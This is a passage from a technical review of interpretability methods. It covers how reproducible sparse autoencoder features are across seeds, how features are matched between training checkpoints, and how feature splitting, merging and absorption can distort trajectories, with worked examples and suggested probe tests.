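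Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words. If these dictionaries had come from two checkpoints, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model had lost a legal concept during training.

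Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a more encouraging figure. They match the decoder directions of two dictionaries and average the cosine similarity over all $n$ pairs:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)\big|,$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the partner of feature $i$. TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This doesn't contradict the 42%, because an average cosine of 0.80 is not the same as 80% of features being shared. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size, ignored the encoder, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

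### The retraining baseline

Let $b$ be the share of features that match between two dictionaries for one checkpoint, and $m$ the share that match between neighbouring checkpoints. If a fraction $s$ of the features survive in the model, and each survivor is as likely to find a match as it would be in an unchanged model, then

$$m = b\,s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{m}{b}.$$

Suppose that 60% of features match between dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds, and 45% match between checkpoints. Retraining alone leaves 40% of features unmatched, so the 55% unmatched between checkpoints overstates how many features the model lost. The estimated survival rate is 0.45/0.60, or 75%, which means the model lost about 25%.

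The calculation assumes that the two kinds of loss are independent, which may well be false. Suppose half the features are robust, with a 90% chance of matching between seeds, and half are fragile, with a 30% chance. The baseline is still 60%. If all the robust features survive and all the fragile ones vanish, the match between checkpoints is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, and the survival rate is 50%. If all the fragile features survive along with two-thirds of the robust ones, the match is again 45%, but the survival rate is 83%. A 60% baseline and a 45% match are therefore consistent with any survival rate from 50% to 83%.

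Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features, which are active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million, and 0.96 for the most common ones. If rare features are also more likely to disappear from the model, the simple ratio will overestimate survival. Calculating the ratio separately for rare and common features would reduce the error.

Researchers should measure the baseline at both checkpoints, because the feature has to reappear in the later dictionary. If the baseline in the example were 60% at the earlier checkpoint but 50% at the later one, the survival estimate would rise to 90%. The two baselines may differ most at the start of training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 from different seeds and found that very few features reappeared reliably. Some of the many births that Stecher and colleagues counted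 between steps 0 and 1,000 may therefore be seed noise, though Stecher and colleagues matched features by firing pattern and the GPT-2 test matched them by direction.

The baseline dictionaries also need to differ from each other in the same way as the checkpoint dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose discuss an earlier study that successfully matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. They learned from DeepMind, which trained the dictionaries, that all of them started from the same seed. A shared seed can also raise the match between checkpoint dictionaries, so dividing by a baseline from different seeds could make survival look too high.

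The ratio estimates survival for a whole group, so it can't show whether a particular feature survived. To check a particular feature, researchers can train several dictionaries on the later checkpoint. If a surviving feature has a 60% chance of appearing in each dictionary, it will be missing from a single dictionary 40% of the time, but from all five of five independent dictionaries only about 1% of the time.

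### How the noise builds up over several checkpoints

Small losses at each step compound over a long lineage. Stecher and colleagues' study has six steps. If 90% of features match between seeds, noise alone leaves $0.9^6$, or 53%, of lineages intact after six steps. If only 60% match, fewer than 5% remain intact.

These figures are based on every feature having the same chance of failing at every step. If the same 10% of features always failed and the rest never did, 90% of lineages would still be intact after six steps. To find out how the failures are distributed, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, it counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature.

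On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of them, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. If every feature had a 75% chance of reappearing at each step, only 18% of lineages would last six steps. With the measured mix, at least 38% would last that long from the stable features alone, because $0.52 \times 0.95^6$ is about 0.38. Noise therefore breaks fewer long lineages than it would if every feature had the average rate, and researchers can identify many of the features at risk by retraining dictionaries at a single checkpoint.

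### Four meanings of "stable"

The matching rules above mostly treat a feature as stable if a similar direction appears again. Researchers also use "stable" for three other properties, and a feature can have one without the others.

| What stays the same | How researchers measure it | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Cosine similarity of the decoder directions | The text on which the feature is active |
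| Firing pattern | Similarity of activations on the same tokens | The vector the feature adds |
| Effect when removed | Change in the model's output | The effect on other inputs |
| Subspace | Overlap between the spaces that groups of features span | Every individual feature |

### Finding the same partner is not enough

Matching encoder and decoder directions separately seems like a strong test, because two independent matchings would rarely pick the same partner by chance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that with unlimited data, the two matchings will almost certainly agree under certain conditions. Both dictionaries must minimise the same loss on data from the same distribution. Training must reach the lowest possible loss, and all dictionaries with that loss must contain the same features apart from their order. The best matching must also be clearly better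 than any other.

Real dictionaries may not meet these conditions. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local optima of the loss. If they are right, training does not reliably reach the lowest one.

Even when the matchings agree, the features may be quite different. The team trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens:

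| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: both cosines above 0.7 as well | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: both cosines above 0.7 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

In one matched pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. The high rates of agreement on partners may also be partly due to shared starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance among thousands of features. The dictionaries probably started from the same random weights, so some features could have matched because neither had changed much from those weights.

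With 25 million training tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, but fewer than half the features met the stricter rule. Stecher and colleagues trained each dictionary on only 256,000 tokens, about a twentieth of the smallest amount here. However, they followed only common features. In the frequency range that includes their cut-off, Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.89 between seeds, though with much better-trained dictionaries.

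More training data doesn't eliminate unstable features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, their share levelled off at about 8% as the training data increased to 10 billion tokens.

### Firing patterns depend on the text

Suvorikova and colleagues compare firing patterns with optimal transport, which can divide one feature's weight among several partners. They trained five small dictionaries for a model that writes children's stories. One feature in the first dictionary and one in the second were most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". The comparison assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. A yes-or-no match would not show that the first feature is almost entirely preserved in the second, while nearly half of the second has to be matched with something else.

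How much the dictionaries agreed also depended on the text used for the comparison. They agreed less on stories about families than on stories about animals, and when the team trained 20 dictionaries, all 190 pairs showed this difference. In three larger models, tests with ten seeds showed no clear difference between the two topics. Still, researchers should use the same text for the retraining baseline as for the comparison between checkpoints, because otherwise a change of text could look like a change in the model.

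Weakly used features accounted for a disproportionate share of the mismatch between dictionaries. In the larger models, the features responsible for the bottom tenth of the total squared activation accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch, while those responsible for the top half accounted for 16% to 29%.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match. It uses two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five dictionaries in each of three settings. Let $\delta$ be the change in the model's output after removing a feature, and $\delta'$ the change after removing its match instead. The error, summed over the test images, is

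$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}.$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If removing the match has an effect in the same direction but half as large, the error is exactly 0.25, so the pair just passes.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 2,560 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
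| Passed the output test | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Pass rate among high-cosine pairs | 59% | 79% | 89% |

Between 12% and 70% of all pairs passed. Every pair that passed in these settings had both cosines above 0.7, but 208 of the 512 high-cosine pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed. None of 4,608 pairs passed when the team shuffled the matches at random.

A cheaper test compares what the two features add at their own layer, without running the rest of the model. Its error is

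$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the two firing patterns, and $r$ the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. Two features with identical activations and a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of 1 + 1 − 1.4, or 0.6, far above the limit of 0.25. The usual cosine threshold therefore accepts pairs that add substantially different vectors.

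This test predicted the wrong outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. The test was devised after the main results were known, but it also did better than the cosine rule on new images and a new sample of features. It takes less compute than the output test and may suit checkpoint comparisons better, because the later layers change during training too.

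The pass rates may not apply to language models, but they show that a high cosine between matched features from two dictionaries is not enough to assume that an intervention tested with one will work the same way with the other.

### Different features in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can share no features and still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose that the first has three features along the coordinate axes of a three-dimensional space, while the second uses the columns of

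$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&2\\2&2&-1\\-1&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

These columns are also perpendicular and have length one. Each number in the matrix is the cosine between a direction from the first dictionary and one from the second, and none exceeds 2/3. With a threshold of 0.7, all three features fail to match, although both sets of directions can reconstruct every vector in the space. (The example allows negative activations, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder does not.)

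*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* produced the same effect with artificial data. The data had 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of them in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because the dictionaries found the plane but divided it into different features.

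The unstable features for GPT-2 may be similar. The main directions spanned by one seed's unstable features also described other seeds' unstable features well. But the unstable features spread over the equivalent of about 60% of all dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains 60% of a random vector's squared length on average, so agreement between such large subspaces is weak evidence. The paper says its results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

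Unstable features also matter less individually. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To allow for this, the team removed four unstable features for every stable one, and removing the unstable ones still harmed reconstruction and prediction much less. Substrings were mentioned in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable features. A missing feature for a word fragment is therefore weaker evidence that the model has changed than a missing feature for a grammatical construction.

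A shared subspace isn't enough to transfer an intervention on one feature. In the three-dimensional example, suppose activations vary equally in every direction and we want to remove the first dictionary's first feature using only features from the second. Even the best weighted sum of their contributions has an error of 0.59. This may help explain why, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, replacing the matched feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 304 to 345 at layer 6 of DINOv2.

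### Making dictionaries more reproducible

One response to seed dependence is to change how dictionaries are trained. Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report consistency across runs, because otherwise they may spend time interpreting features that arose by chance in a single run. They also argue that a description is more useful if another run reproduces it, in reply to the objection that features are only a useful description and need not be unique.

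They also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK dictionaries. If a dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly from $k$ features, and no two different codes with $k$ features give the same vector, then its directions are unique apart from their order and scale, given enough varied examples. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, where $n$ is the number of features. With 16,384 features and 32 active at a time, that is more than $10^{200}$ examples.

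In practice, far fewer examples can be enough. For a test with 16 artificial features, three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but TopK dictionaries trained on 50,000 recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Real dictionaries leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

The evidence is mixed on which type of dictionary is most reproducible. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries the most consistent on Pythia-160M, while Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports Paulo and Belrose's result. With about 60 active features per token, 81% of the features in its ReLU dictionaries were stable, compared with 52% for TopK. But the ReLU dictionaries gave a less complete description, explaining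 83.3% of the variance compared with 89.2% for TopK.

Dictionary size also affects how closely retrained dictionaries match. When Song and colleagues fitted 160 entries to 80 artificial features, the dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77. With more entries than true features, each run can learn different approximations, so two dictionaries can both be close to the true features and still differ from each other.

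Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\big(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_2^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2\big).$$

The decoder directions have a fixed length, so in practice the penalty acts on the encoder. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of living features that met the strict matching rule across three seeds from less than 2% to about 35%. But it also killed about 90% of the features, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 with 40 active features per token. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than the rise in their share.

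The penalty also seemed to make steering more effective. Adding a feature's direction changed the model's text in the expected way in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%. But the 13.0% figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features because the team couldn't obtain a valid description for them. Counting all trials of those features as failures would reduce it to 8.0%.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary dictionary of about the same final size would learn similar features, but they didn't test this. Losing features could be a serious problem for studies of training. A concept that has just begun to form may be too weak or rare to keep its dictionary entry, so the penalty could make it seem to form later than it did.

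Another option is to train several dictionaries and combine their most reproducible features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled the features from several dictionaries, removed duplicates, built a new dictionary of the usual size from the features that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. But the method multiplies the training compute needed at every checkpoint, and the final training made some of the selected features less reproducible.

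Researchers could also train dictionaries together and reward them for agreeing. This is reasonable when the dictionaries differ only in seed and come from the same checkpoint. If they came from different checkpoints, features would appear to persist partly because the training had rewarded persistence.

### Following groups instead of single features

The other response is to stop treating every feature as a unit and follow a group of features or the subspace they span. If $P$ projects activations onto the subspace and $\Sigma_t$ is their covariance at checkpoint $t$, the share of variance inside it is

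$$v(t) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P\,\Sigma_t)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_t)}.$$

This number doesn't depend on how a dictionary divides the subspace into features, so two dictionaries trained from different seeds will produce the same curve if they learn the same subspace.

However, tracking the whole subspace hides changes within it. If the variance along one direction falls from 4 to 1 while the variance along another rises from 1 to 4, the total stays at 5, although one concept may have replaced another. A subspace is also harder to label than a single feature, and a large one may contain many unrelated concepts. Researchers would still need several seeds to learn which features belong together. Groups are therefore most useful for features that don't reappear individually, and stable features can still be tracked one at a time.

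### A frozen dictionary still depends on its seed

Researchers fit a frozen dictionary or a crosscoder only once, so differences between seeds add no noise to comparisons over time. But the seed still influences which directions either method follows. If two frozen dictionaries trained with different seeds share only 42% of their features, more than half the trajectories from the first have no close counterpart in the second, even if they look smooth.

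The trajectory of an unshared feature still correctly measures activity along its direction, but researchers using a dictionary trained from another seed might not have examined that direction. Repeating the analysis with a second frozen dictionary would show which trajectories recur, and it requires only one extra dictionary rather than one for every checkpoint.

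## When features split, merge or absorb one another

One-to-one matching gives each feature at most one successor. But a feature that responds to animals can give way to one for dogs and one for cats, and a rule that picks a single partner can't describe that. Three events cause this kind of trouble:

- In *splitting*, several narrower features replace one feature.
- In *merging*, one broader feature replaces several.
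- In *absorption*, a general feature stops firing where a more specific one has taken over its job. The "animal" feature stays in the dictionary but no longer fires on dogs, because the "dog" feature now adds the animal direction as well as its own.

Features can split, merge or absorb one another because the model changed or because the dictionary did. For example, a model that treated dogs and cats alike may learn to distinguish them during training. But a dictionary with more entries, or a different sparsity setting, may also divide what the model still treats as one feature, and that split isn't evidence of a change in the model.

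### One parent and several children

Suppose that an "animal" feature fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens, always at the same strength. At the next checkpoint, a "dog" feature fires on 60 of those tokens and a "cat" feature on the other 40. If the parent's firing rate is $p$ and a child fires on a share $s$ of the parent's tokens and nowhere else, their correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{s\,(1-p)}{1 - s\,p}}.$$

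With $p = 0.1$, this gives 0.76 for "dog" and 0.61 for "cat". Both pass a threshold of 0.5, but one-to-one matching can accept only one, so it records "dog" as the continuation of "animal" and "cat" as a birth. If the parent splits into four equal parts instead, each child correlates with it at 0.48. All four fall below the threshold, so the matching records one death and four births.

A child needs at least 28 of the parent's 100 tokens to pass, so the history depends on how evenly the concept divides. It also depends on small details of the measure. Suvorikova and colleagues use a version of firing similarity that doesn't subtract the means. For a child of this kind, it equals $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the child's share of the parent's tokens. Each child in the four-way split then scores exactly 0.50, and a rule that accepts 0.5 or more would classify the split as one continuation and three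 births.

One-to-one matching records a merge as the reverse of a split. If "dog" and "cat" merge into "animal", it records "dog" as continuing and "cat" as dying. If a Japanese feature and an English one merged in the bilingual model that Inaba and colleagues studied, it would record one of them as dying.

### What each method reports

The same split looks different under the other methods. Suppose that at the early checkpoint the model adds a unit vector $a$ on every animal token. By the late checkpoint it also adds $0.75\,g$ on dogs and $-0.75\,g$ on cats, where $g$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $a$. The resulting dog and cat vectors, $a + 0.75\,g$ and $a - 0.75\,g$, each have length 1.25 and a cosine of 0.8 with $a$. Their cosine with each other is 0.28.

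| Method | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Frozen early dictionary | "Animal" stays at the same strength on all 100 tokens |
| Frozen late dictionary | "Dog" and "cat" both fire on all animals at first, then only on their own |
| Crosscoder | "Dog" and "cat" are separate features at both checkpoints |
| Inherited dictionary | The "animal" entry narrows to dogs, and another entry takes on cats |
| Separate dictionaries, matched one to one | "Dog" continues "animal", and "cat" is born |

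The frozen early dictionary doesn't capture the split at all, because the new difference lies outside its one animal direction and ends up in the reconstruction error. On animal tokens, the squared error grows from zero to 36% of the activations' squared length. Researchers would have to look at this squared error to notice the split. The average error vector, which can show that a concept's direction has rotated, has a length of only 0.15 here because the errors for dogs and cats nearly cancel out.

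With the frozen late dictionary, the result depends on the threshold. The early animal vector has a component of 0.8 along both the dog and the cat direction. If the threshold is 0.5, both features fire on all 100 tokens at first. Mean activation over the 1,000 tokens then falls from 0.080 to 0.075 for the dog feature and from 0.080 to 0.050 for the cat feature, so the cat feature seems to weaken while the model is learning about cats. If the threshold is 1, neither feature fires at first, and both seem to emerge later in training.

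The crosscoder can use the late activations to tell dogs from cats at both checkpoints, and its L1 penalty is lower if it learns separate dog and cat features. On a dog token, the penalty is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 for a "dog" feature present at both checkpoints, but 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75 for a lasting "animal" feature plus a late feature for the difference. The model then appears to have had separate dog and cat features before it could tell the two apart. The decoder directions reveal the actual order, since those for dog and cat coincide at the early checkpoint and separate later. Researchers could search for such forks by comparing features with one another at each checkpoint, as well as comparing each feature with itself at earlier checkpoints.

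The inherited dictionary's outcome is only the most likely one. SAE-Track would classify the first entry as shifting and the second as grouping, and these labels wouldn't show that both entries came from the same parent.

### Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely

A dictionary can produce all these patterns without any change in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether dictionaries find *canonical units*, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A feature that lowers the reconstruction error carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises the error repeats information the smaller dictionary already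 had, so that information is added twice.

Features whose cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and the others tended to raise it. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smallest dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger dictionary. A small dictionary can therefore lack a feature for a concept that the model represents.

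The remaining features were mostly variants of old ones, and some resembled several old features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can have three features for colours and three for shapes, with two active at a time. A larger one can have nine features such as "blue square", with one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they contain no new information. "Blue" has then split into three features, one of which merges it with "square".

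The team looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second, small dictionary on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown leaves out much of what distinguishes the features.

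If there are no canonical units, "animal" has no correct number of parts. Researchers can still ask whether its division changed between checkpoints, provided both dictionaries have a similar resolution. Using the same number of entries helps but doesn't guarantee a similar resolution. If the model stops representing some other concept, the entry that becomes free may be used to divide "animal" further, even if the model represents animals as it did before.

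### Why general features develop holes

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption while studying how dictionaries represent a word's first letter (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seemed to respond to words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

The team compared the main feature and the "short" feature with the direction of a linear probe for words starting with S. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction as the main feature did. Removing the "short" feature affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other feature, but had little effect if the team first took the S direction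 out of it. The model still represented the first letter of "short", and the only change was that the dictionary now captured that information in a different feature.

An experiment with four artificial concepts reproduced absorption. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with a more common one, the common concept's feature stopped firing on those examples, and the rarer concept's feature included both concepts' directions. This lowers the sparsity penalty. Two perpendicular contributions of length 1 add 1 + 1 = 2 to an L1 penalty if they belong to separate features, but only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, if one feature adds both. In a TopK dictionary, absorption frees one of the $k$ places.

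To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main features for that letter were active. They counted a case only if one other feature pointed slightly along the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on the spelling than any other feature. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in dictionaries with more entries or fewer features active at once. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which several features absorb the letter together. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, since a dictionary has many single-word features that could absorb them, so the rates may differ for a concept like "animal".

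The link with sparsity matters for tracking because a fixed sparsity setting can become stricter as the model trains. If activations shrink by half, the squared error falls to a quarter but the L1 penalty only to a half, so the penalty's relative weight doubles. Stecher and colleagues report that the average activation length at layer 2 of Pythia-160M fell from 30.8 at step 10,000 to 13.6 at the end of training. An L1 dictionary with a constant $\lambda$ could therefore absorb more at later checkpoints even if the relations between concepts hadn't changed. Scaling activations to a common length prevents this, and the TopK dictionaries that Stecher and colleagues used don't have the problem.

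### How absorption distorts a trajectory

Now suppose the model adds $a$ on every animal at both checkpoints, and by the late checkpoint also adds a perpendicular vector $d$ of length 1 on dogs. The animal concept hasn't changed, but in a dictionary fitted to the late checkpoint, the "dog" feature may absorb it. "Dog" then adds $a + d$, and the encoder of "animal" subtracts the dog component from the animal component so that "animal" stays off on dogs.

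If researchers freeze this dictionary and apply it to both checkpoints, "animal" has an activation of 1 on all 100 tokens at the earlier checkpoint. At the later one, it has an activation of 1 − 1 = 0 on the 60 dog tokens and 1 on the other 40. Its mean falls from 0.10 to 0.04, so on a plot the concept appears to lose more than half its strength, although the model has only learned something extra about dogs. As the model learns more about other animals, other specific features may take over more of these tokens, and the curve could keep falling.

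When dictionaries are trained separately, absorption can make matching by firing pattern pick the wrong feature. Suppose the old "animal" feature correlates at 0.76 with the new "dog" feature, which fires on 60 of its tokens, and at 0.61 with the new "animal" feature, which fires on 40. Matching by firing pattern then pairs the old feature with "dog" and leaves the new "animal" feature looking newly formed. Matching by direction correctly pairs the two "animal" features, because the old one has a cosine of 1 with the new "animal" feature and only 0.71 with "dog". When the two kinds of matching disagree in this way, absorption is a likely reason.

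In a crosscoder, absorption can affect every checkpoint at once. The shared code may leave dogs out of "animal" from the start, so the feature's curve covers only the other animals, without showing a false decline. For all these methods, the simplest check is to train a probe for the general concept at each checkpoint and plot its score beside the feature's trajectory. If the feature declines but the probe's accuracy doesn't fall on the tokens where the feature stopped firing, the network still represents the concept.

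### One concept in several stages

Crosscoders can also divide a concept over time. In an appendix, Ge and colleagues describe three features from their largest Pythia-160M crosscoder that all respond to long passages with repeated text. Each appears and vanishes abruptly during training, and no two exist at the same time. Viewed separately, the features suggest that the model learned something, lost it and learned something else.

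The team then looked for features with similar directions (cosine above 0.7) in crosscoders with between 6,144 and 98,304 features. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint, whatever the crosscoder's size. But larger crosscoders had more features that replaced one another over the whole run. All the crosscoders used the same checkpoints, so the number of apparent births and deaths depended on the crosscoder.

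Ge and colleagues suspect that the model gradually refined which tokens activate this concept, and that the larger crosscoders had enough entries to give each version its own feature. This fits their observation that such splitting mostly affects features that fire often. A separate entry reduces the error much more for these features because the change affects more tokens. If the pattern changes on a tenth of a feature's tokens, that is 2% of all tokens for a feature active on 20% of them, but only 0.01% for one active on 0.1%. The gradual refinement may therefore be real, but its division into stages comes from the crosscoder.

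Researchers can look for such relays by searching for features with similar directions that are active one after another. Adding up their contributions at each checkpoint would give one curve for the whole concept. Repeating the analysis with a smaller crosscoder would show whether the breaks stay in the same places.

### Matching one feature to several

The most direct way to handle splitting is to let a feature match several partners. Suvorikova and colleagues prove how optimal transport behaves in two simplified cases. In the first, a feature splits into children that share its direction and divide its tokens between them, and the method gives each child its share of the parent's total squared activation. In the animal example, "dog" receives 60% and "cat" 40%. In an even four-way split, each child receives 25%. Neither split produces a false death. Squaring gives strong activations extra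 weight, so if dogs activated the feature twice as strongly as cats, "dog" would receive 86%.

In the second case, one dictionary has separate "animal" and "dog" features, and in the other "dog" has absorbed "animal" on all 60 dog tokens. If both concepts have strength 1, the squared activations divide like this:

| From the first dictionary | To "animal" | To the absorbing "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" (100) | 40 | 60 |
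| "Dog" (60) | 0 | 60 |

The first row, 40 and 60, would look the same if "animal" had only split. Only the second row shows that the absorbing feature also took in an existing "dog" feature. Researchers therefore need to trace where each new feature's weight comes from as well as where the old feature's weight goes. The proofs cover only these few features. In a full dictionary, all the features compete for matches, so the shares may be less clear.

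A simpler measure is *containment*, the share of one feature's tokens on which another feature is also active. The old animal feature is active on all of the dog feature's tokens, so the containment is 1. It would also be 1 for each part of a four-way split. Unlike correlation, containment isn't lower just because the child feature is active on fewer tokens.

Stecher and colleagues use containment to arrange features of different layers into a hierarchy, but they use the name "Containment Index" for more than one quantity. Their formula divides the number of tokens two features share by the number of tokens for the first feature, which gives 0.6 when "animal" is first and "dog" is second. But to link a broad feature to a narrow one, they divide by the narrow feature's tokens, which gives 1 for the same pair. They also report an index of 243 for a feature active on words such as "Although"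 and "However". Neither division can give more than 1, so this index is apparently the number of features below that one in the hierarchy, though the paper gives no formula for the count.

Containment may also be high by chance, because a feature active on 30% of all tokens will cover about 30% of any unrelated feature's tokens. Stecher and colleagues try to exclude such cases by requiring a "lift" above 2, but their printed formula divides by the narrow feature's firing rate twice. For two unrelated features, the result is 1 divided by that rate, which is above 2 whenever the narrow feature is active on fewer than half the tokens. If they calculated lift as printed, the test excludes almost nothing, and the links depend on their other criteria. They consider only three of the seven broad features directly below the "Although" feature to be real specialisations of it.

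They also argue that their hierarchy doesn't come from absorption, since linked features rarely share many of their eight top tokens. But absorption itself reduces overlap, because the general feature doesn't fire where the specific one does. If "dog" fully absorbed the dog cases from "animal", containment at a single checkpoint would be 0, while comparing the late "dog" with the early "animal" would still give 1. Containment is therefore more useful between checkpoints than within one.

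Leask and colleagues' method could be used to follow whole groups of features. They link features from two dictionaries if the features' directions are similar enough, and treat every connected set as one group, which may have several members from each dictionary. In the animal example, the group would contain "animal" at the early checkpoint and "dog" and "cat" at the late one, and would cover the same 100 tokens throughout. The group's curve continues through a split, but it can't show when "dog" and "cat" became separate features. Groups can also grow too large, because a chain of similar pairs can connect features that have little in common.

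Another option is to train dictionaries that resist absorption. In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues proposed nested dictionaries, which they call Matryoshka sparse autoencoders after the Russian dolls. The first few entries have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\| x - b_{\text{pre}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i \Big\|_2^2,$$

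where $m$ runs over the chosen sizes. If "animal" is in the smallest set and "dog" is not, switching "animal" off on dogs leaves the smallest set with nothing to describe them, which raises its error. This should keep general features whole as long as they remain in the inner sets. But researchers choose the sizes, and each new fit decides which features go where. A feature that moves from an inner set to an outer one between checkpoints may lose its protection, and its trajectory could then fall for the old reason.

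### Testing whether the model itself has split a concept

None of these remedies shows whether the model or the dictionary caused a split. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's activations and outputs. One good test is whether a probe can separate dogs from cats at the late checkpoint but not at the early one. They could adapt the probes that Ge and colleagues trained for crosscoder features.

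The probe should be trained and tested only on the parent's tokens. In the example, a probe that detects animals but can't distinguish dogs from cats would label all 100 animal tokens as dogs. It would make 40 mistakes and score 96% over the full 1,000 tokens, but only 60% on the animal tokens alone. The test should also use words that weren't in the training data, such as "beagle" and "Siamese" after training on "poodle" and "tabby", so that the probe can't pass by memorising words.

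The other test is whether the distinction affects the model's predictions. On a dog token, researchers can subtract the average dog activation, add the average cat activation, and see whether "meows" becomes more likely than "barks". This test is needed even when two directions are similar. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if the part they share doesn't affect the later layers.

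A new effect alone doesn't establish a split at the layer under study, because the later layers change during training too. The two tests are more informative together:

| A probe separates dogs and cats | Swapping them changes predictions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the late checkpoint | Only at the late checkpoint | The model split the concept |
| At both | Only at the late checkpoint | Later layers began to use an existing distinction |
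| At both | At both | The dictionary split the concept |
| Only at the late checkpoint | At neither | The model represents the difference but doesn't use it for this prediction |

Researchers can also train larger dictionaries on the early checkpoint, using several random seeds. If these dictionaries regularly contain separate "dog" and "cat" features, the later split is more likely to come from dictionary resolution. If only one seed produces both features, ordinary variation between fits could explain the pair.

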